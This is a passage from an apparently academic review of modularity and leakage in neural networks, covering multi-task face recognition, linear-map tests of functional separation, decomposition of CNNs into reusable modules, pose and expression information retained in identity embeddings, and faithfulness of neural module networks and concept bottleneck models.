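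Every side task helped. Learning pose raised the score by about three points on profiles and by less than one on frontal faces, as one would expect if it helps the network allow for the angle of the head. But learning expression helped nearly as much on profiles, so at least some of the benefit is probably not specific to pose.

In the what-and-where networks of Rueckl and colleagues, sharing could do harm because two jobs might push the same weight in opposite directions. They can also push it in the same direction. Let g be the gradient of the identity error over the shared weights and h the gradient of the pose error. A small training step of size s against both lowers the identity error by about

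s · (g·g + λ · g·h)

where g·h means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. If g = (3, 1) and h = (1, 2), then g·g = 10 and g·h = 5. With λ = 0.1, adding the pose task raises the bracket from 10 to 10.5. If h = (−2, 1) instead, g·h = −5 and the bracket falls to 9.5.

This explains only how quickly the error falls on the training pictures. Yin and Liu attribute their gain on new people to the way the side tasks discourage the network from mixing pose, lighting and expression into the numbers it uses for identity.

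With adjusted shares, the shared network was slightly less accurate on the side tasks than a separate network for each task. Accuracy fell from 99.87% to 99.81% on pose, from 96.43% to 93.40% on lighting and from 92.44% to 91.47% on expression. With equal shares, accuracy on expression fell to 79.97%. Sharing may not be the cause, because each separate network gave its task a weight of 1, while the three side tasks in the shared network had a combined weight of only 0.1.

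Training adjusts the shares to reduce the total error, and the easiest way to do that is to move weight to whichever task already has a low error. If the errors on pose, lighting and expression are 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, equal shares add 0.053 to the total, while giving everything to pose adds only 0.01. In practice, pose soon took the largest share, then lost some of that share once the network had nearly learned the task, and the other two tasks caught up. With a different set of tasks, the hardest one might never get enough weight to be learned.

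### How far the shared network divided itself

The design did not reserve any of the 320 numbers for a particular task, but the trained network divided them among the tasks to some extent. For each number, Yin and Liu added up the absolute weights connecting it to each task. Identity relied mostly on about 280 of the numbers, while pose, lighting and expression each had large weights on a small block of others. They then matched faces using only the numbers most important to identity, adding more in order of importance. Accuracy rose at first, then dropped when they added the numbers that served the side tasks.

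The weights alone are weak evidence, since a number with a large weight has little effect if it hardly varies. The drop in accuracy is better evidence, but a double dissociation would also require showing that removing the identity numbers leaves pose estimation unharmed.

Yin and Liu also tried a version of their network that partitions faces again, into left profiles, frontal views and right profiles, and learns extra identity weights for each group. To compare two faces, it combines the distances for all nine pairs of groups, weighting each distance by the probability of that pair. If one face is frontal with probability 0.7 and a left profile with probability 0.3, and the other is certainly frontal, the frontal-frontal distance gets a weight of 0.7 and the left-frontal distance a weight of 0.3. Rowley's router discarded this kind of uncertainty by passing on a single angle.

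The partition raised the overall score only from 79.35% to 79.55%, and scores on left profiles fell slightly. It helped more in an easier test with no changes of expression, where the network trained on identity alone scored 88.45%, the shared network 90.08%, and the shared network with the partition 91.27%. At 90 degrees, all three found the right person about 77% of the time, so neither sharing nor partitioning helped much with the hardest view.

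The gains were also small on everyday photographs. These had no true pose labels, so Yin and Liu trained on a program's estimates. On LFW, a standard test of whether two pictures show the same person, the three networks scored 97.87%, 98.07% and 98.27%, each with a reported spread of about 0.6 points. The case for sharing is therefore strongest where the training labels are good and the faces turn a lot.

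### Identity and expression in one network

In *Emergence of Interpretable Functional Specialization in Neural Networks*, Tazi, Berger and Freiwald (2023) trained three copies of VGG11, a CNN with eight convolutional layers: one on identity, one on expression and one on both. The photographs showed 70 people with seven expressions from five angles. To measure what each network had learned, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations in its second-to-last layer. The joint network did at least as well on each task as the network trained on that task alone.

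However, the joint network had twice as much training data. The researchers split the photographs into two sets of 2,450 and trained each single-task network on one set and the joint network on both. A single-task network might have done as well with the same number of photographs. The researchers found the same pattern with larger collections, using interview clips for identity and about 30,000 pictures for expression, but again only the joint network was trained on both.

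Tazi and colleagues also made heatmaps of the areas that most affected the joint network's outputs. For expression, the area was a narrow vertical strip from above the eye to the mouth. For identity, it was larger and included the outline of the face. The two areas lay on opposite sides of the face, which may be an accident of training, since the two halves look much alike. The heatmaps show that the tasks depend on different parts of the image, but not whether separate filters handle them. Dobs and colleagues needed lesions to establish that in their object-and-face network.

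### Two functions in the same two neurons

Ablating filters reveals a division between functions only if each filter serves mainly one of them. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that this method misses many divisions, because a network can keep two functions separate even when neither has its own neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons. An identity signal i is 1 for Anna and −1 for Ben, and a pose signal p is −1 for a head turned left and 1 for a head turned right. The neurons compute

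neuron 1 = (i − p)/√2 and neuron 2 = (i + p)/√2

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, facing left | 1.41 | 0 |
| Anna, facing right | 0 | 1.41 |
| Ben, facing left | 0 | −1.41 |
| Ben, facing right | −1.41 | 0 |

With neuron 1 switched off, the rest of the network receives only neuron 2's value. A positive value still means Anna facing right, and a negative value still means Ben facing left. The other two pictures both produce 0, so the network has to guess the person and the direction. Across all four pictures, it will be right about 75% of the time on each task. Switching off neuron 2 lowers accuracy by the same amount, so ablating individual neurons reveals no specialisation.

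Now plot the pictures as points, with neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical axis, and turn the axes by 45 degrees. The new coordinates are

a = (neuron 1 + neuron 2)/√2 = i and b = (neuron 2 − neuron 1)/√2 = p

Setting a to 0 and rotating back to the original axes gives −p/√2 for neuron 1 and p/√2 for neuron 2. Both neurons are still active, but their activity no longer depends on the person. Identity accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance, while pose accuracy stays at 100%. Setting b to 0 has the opposite effect. The two interventions show a double dissociation between two directions in the layer, although there is none between its two neurons.

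Locatello and colleagues used this kind of mixing to prove that you can't tell from unlabelled photographs which code is right. Labels remove this difficulty, because anyone who knows which pictures show Anna can look for the direction that distinguishes her from Ben.

Rotation isn't always enough to separate identity from pose. Suppose neuron 1 = i and neuron 2 = i + p, where i represents identity and p represents pose. A change of person then moves the point along a diagonal, and a change of pose moves it straight up. These directions are 45 degrees apart, and rotation preserves angles, so it can't align them with two perpendicular axes. A more general linear map can separate them by keeping neuron 1 as the first coordinate and using neuron 2 minus neuron 1, which equals p, as the second.

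Such a map stretches some directions more than others. Its condition number is the greatest stretch divided by the least, which is 1 for any rotation and about 2.6 for this map. If the directions for identity and pose were nearly the same, separating them would take an enormous stretch, which would magnify noise along with the signal. Saha and colleagues therefore limit the condition number in their most flexible definition of modularity.

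They test for modularity at three levels: by sorting neurons into groups, by rotating the axes, and by applying a general linear map. Each level includes the one before, because sorting neurons is a simple case of rotation, and a rotation is one kind of linear map.

### Eleven tasks in 256 neurons

Saha and colleagues first looked for such divisions in recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their activations back into themselves. Each network had 256 units and had learned 11 tasks modelled on psychology experiments. The method works on two tasks at a time:

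1. The researchers multiply the activations by a matrix and divide the result into three blocks, one for each task and one for everything else.
2. They train the matrix, along with a simple readout for each task, so that the first block is enough to do the first task and the second block is enough to do the second.
3. They run the network on new trials. At every step they set one block to zero, use the inverse matrix to get back to ordinary activations, and let the network continue.
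4. They record how much accuracy each task loses.

The score is the smaller of the two intended losses minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if the difference is negative. In the example with Anna and Ben, ablation by neuron gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and ablation after the rotation gives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5.

The main test used two tasks with no computation in common: pointing away from a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. Some networks used softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU whose output can stay near zero, so a unit can be practically off during a task. The others used tanh units, whose output runs from −1 to 1. Judged by how much each unit's activity varied in each task, 74% of the softplus units specialised in one task, compared with 30% of the tanh units.

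| How the researchers divided the activity | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| By neuron | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| By general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search for a better grouping of the tanh neurons raised their score only to 0.08. So a researcher who examined the tanh networks neuron by neuron would conclude that they had no modules, even though the rotation and the linear map reveal a clear division.

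Even a perfect division could not score 1, so the scores are better than they may look. The intact networks were right more than 95% of the time. An answer counted as right if it was within 36 degrees of the target on either side, so random answers would be right a fifth of the time. If a network guesses when the wrong block is removed, the highest possible score is a little under 0.8. The softplus networks score close to that maximum, and the tanh networks score more than half of it.

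In the softplus networks, rotation scored slightly higher than the general linear map, even though every rotation is a linear map. Training evidently doesn't always find the best map, so a low score doesn't prove that the functions are inseparable.

### When the method finds nothing

If a sufficiently flexible linear map could produce a division in any network, finding one would mean little. Among other checks, Saha and colleagues tried pairs of tasks that overlap, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. Even with the most favourable settings for the map, these pairs scored no higher than 0.052 in the softplus networks and 0.002 in the tanh networks.

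Another check used ten tanh networks that received noisy signals about both motion and colour and had to report whichever one a cue indicated. Neither neurons nor rotations separated the two functions, but a linear map scored about 0.26. The maximum possible score was about 0.37, given the networks' 87% accuracy on a two-way choice. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010, so the division depends on something in the network and not just on the map's flexibility.

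Tests on the same networks show that a direction that predicts a signal well may not be one the network relies on. An older method finds the single direction that best predicts the strength of the motion, and another for colour. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, even though each explained about three quarters of the variation in its signal and the two were almost perpendicular, as in an ideal separation. Removing the many-dimensional motion block of the linear map lowered accuracy on motion from 87% to 51% and on colour only to 84%.

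Without the third block, accuracy on both motion and colour fell to about 72%. The network therefore contained a part for each function and a sizeable part that both depended on. Two fully separate modules would each have needed their own version of that shared part.

It is unclear whether the method could separate identity from pose. Recognising a turned face may require working out its angle, in which case the two tasks share computation, like the pairs that the method could not separate. But Yin and Liu's results suggest that much of the information about identity and pose is in different places by the last shared layer.

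### Content and style in networks that classify photographs

For vision, Saha and colleagues took activations from the layer before the output in networks that others had already trained. They tried to separate a picture's content (its objects and layout) from its style (such as its colours and texture). They combined 800 photographs with 800 paintings to produce 640,000 pictures, each showing one photographed scene in the style of one painting. They then trained the matrix so that pictures of the same scene had similar numbers in the content block and pictures in the same style had similar numbers in the style block.

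The test used 100 new scenes, each in the same 100 new styles, so every picture shared its content with 99 others and its style with another 99. For each picture, the researchers retrieved the 99 nearest neighbours according to each block. The first number in each cell below is how many times more often neighbours in the style block shared the picture's style than neighbours in the content block did. The second is the same ratio for content, with the blocks swapped. A value of 1 means no separation.

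| Network | By neuron | By rotation | By linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | 1.1 and 1.0 | 7.2 and 2.6 | 16.1 and 5.3 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 0.9 and 1.7 | 7.4 and 3.4 | 15.3 and 10.1 |
| VGG-19 | 1.4 and 1.1 | 3.5 and 1.6 | 9.9 and 3.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 and 1.0 | 1.2 and 1.1 | 1.2 and 1.2 |

Swin-Base is a transformer, and the others are CNNs. Grouping the neurons achieved little in any of these networks, while the linear map worked well in all but the ResNet. The other ResNets gave similarly poor results, and Saha and colleagues suggest that these networks store style in a form that a linear map can't easily separate. This is a serious exception for anyone who hopes to divide an arbitrary CNN after training, because ResNets are among the most widely used designs.

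The method again failed, as it should, when the researchers randomly shuffled the labels for content and style, and the ratios stayed near 1. It also failed to separate the exact content of a picture of a handwritten digit from the digit's category, which is impossible because the content determines the category. A harder test used pictures that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The content block mostly retrieved pictures with the same shape. The results for texture were less conclusive, because both blocks did well at retrieving pictures with the same texture.

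These results rest mainly on retrieval. Saha and colleagues write in their summary that content and style dissociate under ablation, but for vision they did not remove a block and measure what the network could still do. They call that experiment a natural next step. There is good reason to wait for it, because the directions for motion and colour predicted those signals well, yet removing them made almost no difference.

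The researchers also did not test separating identity from pose. Their definition of content includes both an object's identity and its spatial layout, and two painted versions of a portrait show the same person at the same angle. The content block would therefore contain both identity and pose. Separating them would require new training pairs, some showing the same person at different angles and others showing different people at the same angle, and MultiPIE contains many of both kinds.

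### What a linear map is good for

If a map does separate identity from pose, an engineer can remove pose from an embedding by multiplying it by one matrix, setting the numbers that represent pose to zero and multiplying by the inverse. The engineer doesn't have to retrain the network, even to separate another factor such as smiling, because fitting another map to labelled pictures of smiles would be enough. The engineer can also try several divisions of one network and keep whichever works best.

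The map has some disadvantages compared with physically separate modules. Every neuron still has to run, so separating a function saves no computation. The wiring doesn't show where the function is, so anyone inspecting it has to rely on the matrix. Anyone who trains the network further has to find the parts again, as with the face units in Dobs's network. Saha and colleagues also report that the training is sensitive to settings such as the number of dimensions in each block. In Swin-Base, content and style stayed well separated only when neither block took up more than about 40% of the layer.

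### One module for every class

Software engineers have tried dividing trained networks more literally, by cutting pieces out of them. In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021), Rangeet Pan and Hridesh Rajan split CNNs that classify photographs into a separate module for each class. A network for ten kinds of object becomes ten modules, each of which outputs yes or no for one kind.

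To make the module for cats, they run the network on training pictures of cats and find the positions in each layer's maps that never produce a positive value. They switch off those positions rather than delete weights, because a convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position. The remaining network classifies every picture as a cat, so they run an equal number of pictures of other classes and switch back on some of the positions those pictures activate. Finally, they keep the output for cats and merge all the other outputs into one by averaging their weights.

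The system classifies a picture by running the ten modules side by side and combining their outputs. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, this was on average 1.77 percentage points less accurate than using the original network. The loss ranged from 0.1 to 6.7 points, so a developer would have to measure it for each network. The researchers also compared the parts of each module with those of the whole network and found an average overlap of 0.63, where 1 means identical. Two modules that each contain 63% of a network must share at least 26% of it, so the ten modules are far from being separate sets of parts.

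Qi, Gao and Sun (2022), in *Patching Weak Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition*, remove whole filters, which makes the modules smaller as well as partly inactive. Their program, CNNSplitter, treats each possible module as a string of ones and zeros, with a one for every group of filters that stays. It starts with a population of such strings, keeps the best, recombines them and makes random changes. The score for a set of modules is

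0.9 · accuracy + 0.1 · difference

where the difference measures how few filters the modules have in common. Without that term, the easiest way to get a high score would be to keep every filter in every module.

The reassembled networks lost 2.89 points of accuracy on average, and each module kept 56.76% of the filters. A module needs less computation than the original network, but classifying a picture requires running all the modules. For one network with ten classes, a module needed 164.3 million operations and the original needed 313.7 million, so running all ten modules takes about five times as much computation as running the original.

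In a later version, *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition*, the same group (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) selected the filters through ordinary training and added a small set of new layers to the end of each module. The average loss fell to 0.58 points, with 36.88% of the filters in each module. Some of the improvement may come from the new layers, since they learn from the training pictures and are not part of the original network.

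### Repairing a network by replacing a module

These modules are meant more for repair and reuse than for explanation. Pan and Rajan start from a real failure, in which Google's photo app labelled a Black woman as a gorilla and Google responded by suppressing the label. They suggest that if each class had its own module, a developer could replace the faulty gorilla module with one from a network without the fault, or use the replacement to check doubtful answers. They also mention removing the faulty module, but concede that this would not fix the fault.

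Qi and colleagues tested repair on 90 networks that they had deliberately weakened by using too few layers, stopping training early or leaving out the usual protections against overfitting. For each network, they chose a class it should have recognised better and found the module for that class in a stronger network. They then ran the weak network and the module side by side, and the module's score replaced the weak network's score for that class. The two produce scores on different scales, so the system first converted them to a common range.

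On average, precision for the repaired class rose by 12.54%, so the system was right more often when it named that class. Recall, the share of the class's pictures that the system found, rose by only 2.14%. Accuracy on the other classes rose by 1.18%, because the system mistook fewer of their pictures for the repaired class. The 2023 version raised precision by 17.13% and recall by 4.95%. A few repairs made the results worse. In one half-trained network, precision for ships fell from 100% to 75%.

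The repair works because the module contains more information about the class than the weak network does. The whole strong network could supply the same score, but the module does so with less computation. Modules are also safe to swap because each is a separate copy, so changing one doesn't affect the others. The drawback of copying is that a fault in a filter used by many classes also appears in every module that kept the filter.

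Combining modules from different datasets is harder. When Pan and Rajan built new classifiers from modules that came from a single dataset, accuracy was 2.5% higher than after training from scratch. With modules from two datasets, it was 7.63% lower. A module trained only to distinguish a letter from other letters has not learned to distinguish it from a digit. Qi and colleagues report a smaller drop in accuracy, 2.46%, for new classifiers made from their 2023 modules.

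Rajan's laboratory describes the wider project in *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026). The project began with fully connected networks in 2020 and has since extended to recurrent networks, where adding a module can give a translation model another language. In each case, a module corresponds to one of the network's possible outputs.

For a face network, that would mean one module per person. Each would have to recognise its person from every angle, so each would contain its own copy of whatever the network uses to handle pose. A traveller absent from the training data would have no module. But the technique doesn't depend on classes. Someone could take a network like Yin and Liu's, choose one set of filters that is enough for pose and another that is enough for identity, and count how many filters the two sets share.

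## Does a module do only what its name says?

Calling part of a network "identity" or "pose" helps people understand it only if the label is true and complete. The label is false if the part does some other job, and incomplete if the part does the named job but its output also carries information the name leaves out. Researchers call this leakage. Someone who trusts an incomplete label may assume, for example, that an identity network's output can't reveal which way a person was facing.

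### What identity networks retain about pose

The usual way to look for leakage is a readout. Researchers train a network on identity, freeze its weights, and then train a simple formula to predict something else from its output. For yaw, the formula might be

yaw = b + Σ w(k) · e(k)

where e(k) is the k-th number in the embedding, and b and the weights w(k) are all that the researchers train at this stage.

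Parde, Castillo and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Network Features and the Original Image*, tested linear readouts on two face recognition networks, using 24,502 images of 500 people. The readouts predicted yaw to within 8.06 degrees for one network and 8.59 for the other. They also distinguished level faces from tilted ones 77.0% and 71.5% of the time, and still photographs from video frames 87.1% and 93.3% of the time. These figures slightly overstate the readouts' performance. The reference angles were another program's estimates, and the researchers divided the images at random, so the same people almost certainly appeared in both the training and the test images. Most faces were level, so a readout that always predicted "level" would be right more than half the time.

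A more controlled test gave a similar result. Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, rendered pictures from laser scans of 140 heads, so they knew every angle exactly. They showed each head at five yaw angles from 0 to 60 degrees and under two kinds of lighting. They used a 101-layer network trained to identify 58,020 people from 5.7 million images. A linear readout of its 512-number embeddings estimated yaw with an average error of 6.34 degrees, close to that of the purpose-built pose method in Zhu's tests, although the pictures were different. It also classified the lighting correctly 95.21% of the time. The same embeddings separated the 140 people almost perfectly.

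Parde and colleagues tested whether each of the 320 numbers in one of their networks' embeddings differed between frontal and profile views, using 38 people with at least 20 images of each view. Which numbers changed depended on the person. The researchers had expected some numbers to depend on the view for everyone and others for no one, in which case an engineer could remove the pose information by deleting the first group. For some people, up to 55% of the numbers changed with the view, while for George W. Bush and the singer Bono over 90% showed no significant change. The network was also more accurate at recognising the seven people whose embeddings changed least. Part of the reason may be that these people have features that are obvious from any angle, such as Bono's tinted sunglasses.

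More recent networks are still sensitive to pose. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, studied FaceNet, ArcFace and AdaFace, three widely used designs. They generated over 120,000 artificial face images in which one attribute at a time changed slightly, and recorded the direction in which each change moved the embedding. For two nearby embeddings of the same person, with directions v and v′ of length 1, they calculated

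1 − v · v′

and averaged the result over many pairs. If turning the head moves one embedding in the direction (1, 0) and its neighbour in the direction (0.6, 0.8), the result is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A low average means that the attribute moves neighbouring embeddings in a consistent direction, which Leroy and colleagues interpret as sensitivity to the attribute. A high average means that the directions are disordered, as they would be if the network had learned to cancel the attribute's effect.

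All three networks were most sensitive to head angle and age, and least sensitive to contrast and lighting. Each attribute's score rose most after fine-tuning on artificial faces that varied only in that attribute, so extra training can reduce sensitivity to pose. But the measure ignores how far each embedding moves, so it can't show how much turning the head would change a match score. Low sensitivity to lighting also doesn't mean that the embedding contains no information about it, as Hill's 95% readout shows for another network.

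### Expression and identity

Identity networks also retain expression. In *Facial expression is retained in deep networks trained for face identification*, Colón, Castillo and O’Toole (2021) used 4,060 photographs of 58 actors, each posing seven expressions from five viewpoints. They trained linear readouts of expression on one viewpoint at a time and tested them on the other viewpoints, always with an actor who was not in the training data. Accuracy ranged from 76.8% for happiness to 42.0% for fear, where chance was about 14.3%. Accuracy was roughly the same at every viewpoint.

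Schwartz and colleagues tested leakage in both directions, using the identity and expression networks described earlier. They froze each network and attached readouts to several layers. The readouts were trained on photographs of 70 people from two of three angles and tested on photographs from the third. For comparison, they repeated this with an untrained network and with a network trained on photographs of land and no faces. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the first layer and from the last block of layers.

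| Network trained on | Expression, first layer | Expression, last block | Identity, first layer | Identity, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 17.6 | 44.4 | 9.6 | 53.8 |
| Expression | 17.2 | 53.4 | 9.6 | 20.2 |
| Land photographs | 15.9 | 33.0 | 9.5 | 29.6 |
| Nothing | 16.5 | 16.5 | 7.9 | 6.1 |

In a network trained on identity, the readout of expression improved from 17.6% to 44.4% in later layers, with most of the gain in the last block. If the network had gradually discarded expression, the readout would have become worse.

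The evidence that learning expressions also teaches a network about identity is weaker. The expression network's last block reached 20.2% accuracy on identity, well above the 1.4% expected by chance, but the network trained on land photographs reached 29.6%. Many kinds of image training apparently produce features that help distinguish people, so learning expressions may add nothing specific. It may also have removed some information about identity that more general training would keep. The comparison is rough because the two networks learned from very different numbers of images.

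Schwartz and colleagues also measured how much the directions for identity and expression overlapped. For each layer, they found the five directions along which activations varied most between people and the five along which they varied most between expressions. They then added up the squared cosines of the angles between each identity direction and each expression direction. A pair at 45 degrees adds 0.5 to the total, and a perpendicular pair adds nothing. The total fell from layer to layer, so the two kinds of information became more separate as they became easier to read.

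### Carrying information without using it

A successful readout shows that information is present, but not that it affects what the network does. The readout adds its own trained weights, and the rest of the network may not use the directions the readout relies on. For example, when Saha and colleagues removed directions that predicted motion and colour well, accuracy hardly changed.

In a face embedding, pose can affect the match score without changing the decision. Suppose every embedding has length 1, with 90% of its squared length in directions for identity and 10% in perpendicular directions for pose. Suppose also that the identity parts of different people are perpendicular, as are the pose parts of frontal and profile views. The usual score, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, is then:

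- 1.0 for the same person at the same angle;
- 0.9 for the same person at different angles;
- 0.1 for different people at the same angle;
- 0 for different people at different angles.

With a threshold of 0.5, every decision is correct, even though the pose can be read from the embedding. Hill and colleagues found a similar pattern in real scores. Differences in viewpoint and lighting produced visible peaks in the scores for pairs of pictures of the same person, but identity affected the scores far more.

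Moving the scanned faces towards the average face also made pose matter more. When a face kept only 25% or 50% of what made it distinctive, the embeddings of different people began to group by viewpoint and lighting. The name "identity network" therefore fits the network better for distinctive faces than for these artificially average ones.

Showing that a network uses pose requires ablation. For a layer in the middle of an identity network, a good test would go like this:

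1. Find the directions that carry pose, using one group of people, and set the activations along those directions to zero.
2. Train new readouts on what remains, including nonlinear ones, to check that pose has really gone.
3. Run the rest of the network on new people, and measure verification separately for pairs at the same angle and pairs at different angles.
4. Repeat the test with the same number of randomly chosen directions removed.

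If removing the pose directions hurts verification for pairs at different angles much more than removing random directions does, the later layers probably used something in the pose directions. That could be identity information that also lay there. To check, a researcher could fill the removed directions with values from another person's photograph at the same angle. If accuracy recovers, the later layers were using pose rather than identity from those directions. If removing pose makes no difference, the layer carried pose information that verification didn't use, and if verification improves, the pose information was interfering with it.

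The second step is harder than it looks. Accuracy above chance proves that some information is present, but a readout can score at chance even when the information is there. *TEMPER* (2026), which studies gender and ethnicity in face embeddings, tries several kinds of readout and uses the best result. One readout, a vote among the most similar stored embeddings, scored near chance on ethnicity because 77% of the stored embeddings belonged to white people, so it kept predicting the majority. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) warns that removing linear directions can't rule out nonlinear leakage, so it also tests whether an image generator can reconstruct a recognisable face from what remains.

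### Why an identity network may need pose

Pose information inside an identity network is arguably not a fault, because the network may have to work out the angle of a head in order to ignore it. Suppose Anna's eyes are 64 mm apart, Ben's are 58 mm apart, and the camera is at a known distance. When Anna turns by 25 degrees, her eyes appear to be 64 × cos 25°, or 58 mm, apart, the same as Ben's when he faces the camera. To tell the two apart by this measurement, a network has to divide the apparent distance by the cosine of the yaw, so it needs an estimate of the yaw. It would still be doing the single job of identifying faces, with the yaw estimate as one step.

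Schwartz and colleagues explain their results similarly. In their view, a network that can detect which aspects of a picture come from the person's identity is less likely to attribute them to expression, so separating one kind of information helps to separate the other. This would explain why both readouts improve together, but so would any training that produces generally useful features. Networks that identify people by their bodies also provide some support. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) reports that all the networks tested retained the person's yaw, and that the stronger ones seemed to retain more information unrelated to identity.

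The argument is stronger for the middle of a network than for its output. Once the network has corrected the distance between Anna's eyes, it no longer needs the yaw. The usual comparison between two embeddings couldn't use the yaw to make such a correction anyway, since it only multiplies matching numbers and adds up the results. So if the argument is right, removing pose from a middle layer should harm recognition of turned faces, while removing it from the final embedding should do little harm or even help. If a network passed this test, it would be accurate to call it an identity network even if its middle layers contained a lot of information about pose.

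Giving pose its own module may also reduce how much pose information the other modules retain. *Disentangling Identity and Pose for Facial Expression Recognition* (2022) describes an expression network with separate encoders for pose and identity. It was right 87.66% of the time on faces turned by more than 40 degrees, compared with 81.49% for an ordinary network. The researchers' explanation is that the expression encoder retains little pose information because the pose encoder already represents it. Some of the improvement may come from the identity encoder.

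Training cannot make some labels exact, because the things they describe overlap. *Identity-Expression Ambiguity in 3D Morphable Face Models* (2021) studied computer models that build a face by adding an identity shape and an expression shape. The researchers generated random faces, tried to reproduce each one using identity alone or expression alone, and found that the two sets of possible shapes overlap heavily. From a single picture, it may be impossible to tell whether someone naturally has a wide mouth or is starting to smile.

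### Modules that do each other's jobs

In the neural module networks of Andreas and colleagues, each module has a name, such as *find* or *count*, but the network is trained only to get the final answer right. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) measures whether such modules do what their names suggest.

In the main task, the network decides whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of photographs. For "All the dogs are black", one module should find all the dogs, another should keep only the black ones, and a third should count each group. If the two counts match, the sentence is true. In one example, the network gave the right answer even though its *find* module had missed a dog that wasn't black. The module had apparently combined finding and filtering, so anyone who read its output as "all the dogs" would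 have been misled.

The researchers had experts draw the correct boxes for every step in 536 examples. They compared each module's output with those boxes and calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of the module's boxes that were correct with the share of the correct boxes it found. A perfect match scores 1, but the system could choose only from boxes another program had proposed, so the best possible average was 0.89.

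| How the researchers built the network | Correct answers | F1 score for the modules |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible *count* module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| *Count* only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small *count* module that allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Small *count* module, other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Small *count* module, practice on labelled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 |
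| Small *count* module, both remedies | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The version with the most accurate answers had the least accurate modules. Its *count* module received the image features as well as the earlier modules' output, so it could do the earlier modules' work itself, and training could improve the answers without correcting those modules. The two simpler versions received only the boxes and their probabilities. Adding up the probabilities is crude, since twenty boxes at 5% each would count as one dog, but it forces the earlier modules to produce sensible probabilities.

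The second remedy, hiding the other words, deals with leakage in a module's input. The language model mixes information between words, so its representation of "car" in "red car" may already include the colour. The *find* module can then select red cars by itself, making the *filter* module redundant. Subramanian and colleagues prevented this by removing the other words before computing the representation. For the third remedy, they first trained the *find* and *filter* modules on another collection of pictures, with the correct boxes labelled.

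Together, the remedies lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points compared with the flexible version. They raised the score for *find* from 0.12 to 0.52, but the score for *relocate*, which moves attention to a nearby object, fell from 0.27 to 0.21. Scores also varied by object, averaging 0.71 for finding dogs and 0.05 for finding safety pins.

Similar remedies worked on questions about written passages. Training the modules on automatically generated labels for some intermediate steps reduced their error from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better) and slightly raised the final-answer score, from 65.3 to 65.7. Removing a module that could skip all the steps and answer directly also made the other modules more accurate, but it lowered the final-answer score from 63.5 to 60.8.

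Modules that did their named jobs coped better with new combinations of steps on text, but not on photographs. When a text network had practised questions about maximums and was tested on questions about minimums, the extra labels raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3. On photographs, the network with the least accurate modules tended to do best.

### Scores that carry more than one concept

A concept bottleneck model is closer to a pose network that feeds an identity network. Its first part predicts concepts that people chose in advance, such as "wearing glasses", and its second part uses only those predictions to give the final answer. A doctor or an inspector can then read the concepts to see the reasons for the answer. In most versions, each concept is a score between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no, so the score can also carry information about things other than the concept.

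*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) illustrates the problem with two yes-or-no concepts, where the final answer is yes if either concept is true. Suppose a network that has trained both parts together gives these scores for the first concept:

| First concept | Second concept | Score for the first | Score rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.4 | 0 |
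| Yes | No | 0.7 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 1 |

The rounded score is always right, so the usual test of the first concept finds no errors. But the unrounded score also contains information about the second concept, and the second part of the network can get the final answer from this one number by checking whether it is above 0.25. If an inspector corrected the 0.4 in the second row to 0, the network's answer could change from right to wrong, even though 0 is the correct value for the first concept.

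Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested a larger case. They generated examples from three independent concepts, with the answer "yes" whenever at least two were true, and gave the network scores for only two of them. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" example gets a higher output than a random "no" example, with ties counting as half. The true labels for two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875. Half of the "yes" examples and half of the "no" examples have exactly one of the two concepts, so the labels can't distinguish them. A random pair of one "yes" and one "no" example is therefore tied a quarter of the time, which gives 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. The network reached 0.999, so its two scores must have carried information about the missing concept.

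Mahinpei and colleagues found that the first part still leaks information when the two parts are trained separately, even though it then isn't trained to help with the final answer. They trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", using only digits that were neither. The correct labels were therefore always no, and gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. Yet a second network, trained only on the scores, correctly classified digits as odd or even 69% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

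This happens because a soft score depends on how far the picture is from the boundary between yes and no. In the common design, a picture at signed distance d from the boundary (on a suitable scale) gets the score

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose a "glasses" module gives d = −3.9 for a frontal face and d = −2.4 for a profile, because in profile the shadow beside the nose looks slightly like a frame. The scores are 0.02 and 0.08. Both correctly mean "no glasses", but a later network can use a threshold of 0.05 to tell profiles from frontal faces.

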